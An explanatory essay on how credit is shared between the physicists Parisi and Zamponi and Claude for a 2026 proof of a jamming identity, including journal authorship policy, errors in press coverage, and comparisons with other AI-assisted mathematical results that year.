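In their preprint, Parisi and Zamponi write that Opus 4.7 "essentially derived the proof by itself". Zamponi told Physics World that the "core intuition" belonged to the AI. Parisi seems to have stressed his own part more. On 2 July the Italian education site Orizzonte Scuola ran the headline "L'IA ha avuto l'idea ma io l'ho instradata" ("The AI had the idea, but I put it on the right track"). The article is based on an interview Parisi gave to the newspaper *la Repubblica*, so the "I" is Parisi, although an editor may have shortened his words.

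The two versions are compatible. Parisi and Zamponi steered Claude a good deal by choosing the problem, supplying the equations and the target a + b = 1, having Claude do the numerical work first, and objecting to faulty steps. But they also write that they had never tried this approach themselves, so they can hardly have steered Claude towards the test function.

*La Repubblica* introduced its interview by describing the physicists and Claude as giving each other ideas and correcting each other. Claude caught an equation that Parisi had mistyped, and the physicists caught inconsistencies in Claude's proof.

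Other accounts credit the physicists with more of the mathematics. In *Claude hilft Nobelpreisträger, zwölf Jahre altes Physikrätsel zu lösen*, Hochwarth (2026) titled one section "Claude did not deliver a finished solution". This is true of Claude's first answer but misleading about the whole conversation, in which Claude also corrected the proof and wrote the draft that the physicists edited. Lee writes that the physicists pursued Claude's idea and found the simple resolution themselves.

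Lee was probably following the press statement she quotes, which mentions "several rounds of verification and revision by the authors". "Revision" may just mean the later editing. If it means more, the preprint deserves more weight, because both physicists signed it and it describes the checking, correcting and editing separately, attributing the corrections to Claude.

### Why Claude is not an author

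Claude appears in the last sentence of the abstract but not in the author list. IOP Publishing and the Italian company SISSA Medialab publish the journal together. In its policy on generative AI, IOP Publishing supports responsible use of these tools but warns that they "cannot be legally accountable for published work". The company also belongs to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which sets standards for academic journals, and commits to COPE's principles in its *Ethical policy for journals*.

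COPE's *Generative AI Policy*, as a Ukrainian journal reproduces it, states that AI tools "cannot be listed as an author of a paper". An author must take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest and manage copyright, and a program with no legal standing can do none of these.

The authorship rule is about responsibility, so Claude's absence from the author list is not evidence that its contribution was small. A student who had suggested f(1 − f) would normally have been a co-author. The rule also makes Parisi and Zamponi responsible for anything Claude got wrong. They are therefore responsible for the preprint's false claim that the equation for J has a family of solutions, even if Claude wrote the sentence.

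IOP Publishing's second reason for caution is that the tools "lack the ability to think critically". This is a weaker argument than accountability in this case, because Claude noticed that an equation from a Nobel laureate had no solution.

Claude could not be listed as an author, so any credit has to come from the text. The acknowledgements thank Charbonneau, Kurchan and Urbani for the earlier collaboration and do not mention Claude, but the introduction describes Claude's work in some detail. Readers learn more from that description than from an ordinary author list, which rarely shows who had which idea.

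### The case for publishing the conversation

Zamponi considers transparency the key to using AI responsibly, and gives this as the reason for depositing the full conversation. He also worries that language models encourage poor, pseudo-scientific papers, which strain peer review. He told Physics World, "We desperately need to figure out how to filter and review this influx".

The deposit is most useful for judging credit. Without it, readers would have to trust the two physicists about how much Claude did, and physicists in their position could have reasons to overstate its role to make a better story or understate it to protect their reputation.

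Depositing the conversation helps less with the large number of bad papers. Referees who already have too much to read will not welcome 40 prompts and their answers with each manuscript, and a worthless proof can also come with a long transcript. Checking a proof line by line matters more than knowing how it was produced. A deposited conversation also leaves out abandoned attempts that the researchers made elsewhere.

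The public record covers Claude's route to the proof, including its false steps, but not the physicists' own attempts since 2014.

### The coverage from June to August

The first reports came within a week of the preprint. Bucci's column in the newspaper *Il Foglio* appeared on 8 June. In a forum post the next day, *Jamming's Missing Identity*, Yanjiang (2026) credited the proof to Parisi and Zamponi, "aided by an AI language model".

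A larger round of coverage followed on 1 July, when the journal version and the press statement came out. Hochwarth's article was online in Germany by 9:21 that morning, and Lee's followed in the United States a few hours later. Italian newspapers covered the proof the same day. Live Science reported it later in July, and the Lithuanian news site Lrytas retold the Live Science article on 1 August. Physics World published its own interview with Zamponi in August.

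SISSA Medialab keeps a list of press coverage for the journal. The ten headlines on its first page are in English, Spanish, Chinese, Italian, Kinyarwanda and Indonesian. Six mention the Nobel Prize and none names Zamponi, although he helped create the 2014 theory, checked the proof and gave many of the interviews.

Several errors recur in this coverage.

**The age of the problem.** Lee's headline uses the phrase "Decades-Long Math Mystery", and Live Science's uses "decades-old math puzzle". Both overstate the problem's age, which was about twelve years, though the articles themselves correctly date the relation to 2014. Most other outlets got the age right. Of the seven headlines on SISSA Medialab's page that give it, six put it at ten years or a little more.

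Lee writes that the initial proof "reportedly had a lot of errors", but the statement she quotes says only that it contained errors. Physics World calls the errors minor, and the preprint mentions "some inconsistencies".

The new proof derives only one relation within the 2014 theory. Live Science refers to a "solution to the jamming problem", and Lee also calls the open question "the jamming problem", but jamming as a whole is not a single problem with a solution.

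The theory gives a single value for each of a and b at jamming. Avico, Lee and Live Science all report that the two parameters "always" add up to 1, which wrongly suggests that their values vary.

The press statement's claim that "no one could explain why it was true" also leaves out the 2017 derivation by Franz and colleagues, which reporters could hardly have known about.

Lrytas' *Dešimtmetį mokslininkus gluminęs galvosūkis pagaliau išspręstas* (2026) mistakenly credits the key idea to both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Sonnet only refined minor steps, but the proof paper's abstract names the two models together without separating their roles. Physics World states as fact that Claude has better mathematical reasoning than other models of its kind, but Zamponi said only that it "seemed" so.

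### Does the proof count as a discovery?

In the title of his column, Bucci credits AI with proving a theorem and the mathematician with explaining why it works. He describes a language model as a generator of statements under constraints. The definitions, equations and aims in the prompt are the first constraints, and each new step must then be consistent with the steps before it.

Bucci thinks mathematics suits such a system unusually well because the model does not have to perceive or measure anything. In mathematics, people can make a plausible sentence steadily more precise until it either becomes part of a proof or fails, whereas in ordinary conversation it remains merely plausible. He therefore thinks the models are strongest in the exploratory phase.

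He had been similarly cautious in February, in a column in Il Foglio about an AI result on scattering amplitudes, the quantities physicists use to calculate the outcomes of particle collisions. According to the column's summary, AI is moving into scientific discovery, but a careful reading makes the limits of its contribution clear.

Someone who thinks that Claude discovered the proof can accept all of this. Human mathematicians also learn test functions from textbooks and old proofs, and then try them on new equations. If one of them succeeds where two experts have failed for years, colleagues call it a discovery without first asking whether the idea came from insight or memory. Holding Claude to a stricter standard would need a justification, and an account of how language models work does not provide one. Zamponi takes roughly this position. He told Live Science that the question of pattern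 matching or creativity is moot, because the physicists "could not see the path forward, and Claude did".

A more general version of the argument appeared in May, before the preprint, on an Italian mailing list. Members were debating an open letter that said language models perform cognitive tasks without understanding in the human sense. Beppe replied in *Una visione realistica dell’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) that the question is badly posed until someone defines that kind of understanding scientifically. He added that a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that models only reorganise information already in their data.

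The jamming proof uses a very familiar method, so a sceptic can call f(1 − f) a rearrangement of standard parts, though by that measure most human proofs are rearrangements too. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a result that is harder to dismiss on those grounds. Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture by a method that, according to the magazine, no human had thought of.

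The case for crediting Claude with discovering the proof is stronger than the case against, because nobody had derived a + b = 1 directly from the scaling equations and Claude found the step that makes this possible. But five physicists had found the sum in 2014 and seen that it would connect their theory to Wyart's. Without that connection, a + b = 1 would be a curiosity about two differential equations. The human contribution was therefore mostly to explain why the identity matters. Claude's algebra shows why it is true, so the title of Bucci's column gives the mathematician slightly too much credit.

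AI results do not always come with such an explanation. In July, Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a polynomial map never sends two points to the same place if it stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere. Fortune (2026) reports that in Alpöge's example this factor, called the Jacobian determinant, is −2 at every point, yet the map sends three different points to the same place. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard called the result "very exciting", but Fortune adds that it also left mathematicians unsatisfied. One can check a counterexample by substituting numbers without learning why it exists.

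### Three other results of 2026

#### Knuth's cycles

The closest comparison is a problem from Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who writes *The Art of Computer Programming*. It concerns a grid of m × m × m points that wraps around at the edges, with a one-way arrow from each point to the next in each of the three directions. The task is to find a rule, valid for every m above 2, that divides all the arrows into three closed tours, each visiting every point exactly once.

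Knuth (2026) writes in *Claude’s Cycles* that he had worked on a problem for several weeks when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. He calls the result a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving".

Knuth had posed the problem, and his friend Filip Stappers put it to Claude. According to *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (vaibhawvipul, 2026), Stappers supplied the exact statement, a structured way of working and data for sizes up to 16. Over 31 explorations, he restarted sessions after errors and repeatedly reminded Claude to record its progress. Claude found a general rule for odd sizes m. For even m, it solved sizes 4, 6 and 8 but could not generalise the solutions, and it eventually stopped writing correct programs.

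Knuth proved that the rule for odd m works. In a forum thread titled *Claude's Cycles*, the commenter konne88 called Knuth's introduction misleading for that reason, and said that Claude produced examples that Knuth then generalised. The commenter is right about the proof, but the rule was already general when Knuth received it. Parisi and Zamponi got more from Claude, whose answer contained the argument as well as the idea. They also seem to have supervised it less, although a problem with a page of equations and a known target probably needs less supervision than a long computer search.

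#### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

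In November, a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues on the committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

The jamming preprint has a milder form of the same fault, since it leaves out the 2017 derivation but does not depend on it. The omission is harder to excuse from the physicists than from a model or a company new to the field, because the physicists co-wrote the 2017 paper.

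#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The idea therefore can't be credited to either of them alone, whereas in the jamming proof Claude alone came up with the test function.

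The first version had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that his own computer checks confirmed both this version and a later one of 76,000 lines.

| Result | Who posed the problem | Who had the idea | Who checked it |
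|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming identity | Parisi, Zamponi and three colleagues | Claude | Parisi and Zamponi |
| Knuth's cycles, odd m | Knuth | Claude, with Stappers supervising | Knuth, who wrote the proof |
| Quantum Yang–Mills, existence | Mathematicians and physicists | OpenAI's AI, building on human work | A computer and five outside experts |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Alpöge and Claude | The Lean community and Rubinstein, by computer |

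Humans posed all four problems. The jamming identity is by far the smallest of the results. It is also the only one whose known checkers, apart from the journal's reviewers, all wanted it to be true for the sake of their own theory. But it is short enough that a physicist can verify the central identity in an afternoon. Nobody can read 17 million lines of Lean, so trust in that version depends on the software and on the theorem being stated correctly.

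Parisi, Zamponi and Knuth also reported their results from universities, while the companies that build the models announced the two largest results. By late November, some people had come to see those announcements as the end of an era more than the beginning of one, according to Il Post's *Cosa cambia se i grandi problemi matematici li risolve l'AI* (2026).

### What one success can show

Zamponi told Physics World that generative AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution or the birth of the Internet, or even more. He calls the technology a "telescope for the mind" that lets scientists test ideas faster and work through the literature of fields they have no time to master. He also wants new ways of teaching students to use it responsibly.

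The jamming proof is good evidence for a narrower claim, that a language model can supply the missing idea in a theoretical physics problem that had defeated experts. One example is enough to show this, no matter how carefully the experts chose it.

The proof by Parisi and Zamponi cannot show how often a model succeeds when asked for a missing proof. If a hundred groups asked and five got a proof, the public would see five papers, just as it would if only five groups had tried and all had succeeded. Parisi and Zamponi picked a problem that suited the model, and they would probably not have written a paper about it if Claude had failed. To estimate a success rate, physicists would have to list their open problems beforehand and report every attempt.

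Zamponi has described his next project before knowing how it will end, which makes it useful here. It concerns random sequential addition, which Physics World misnames "absorption". In this process, spheres keep landing until no gap is large enough for another. The empty spaces that remain matter for error-correcting codes. In these codes, each message is a point, and the sphere around it contains the garbled versions that a receiver can still correct, so fitting in more spheres allows more messages.

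Zamponi has contributed most of the ideas on this problem, so Claude's role has been nearly the opposite of its role in the jamming proof. He told Live Science that human guidance "remains indispensable, at least in this case".
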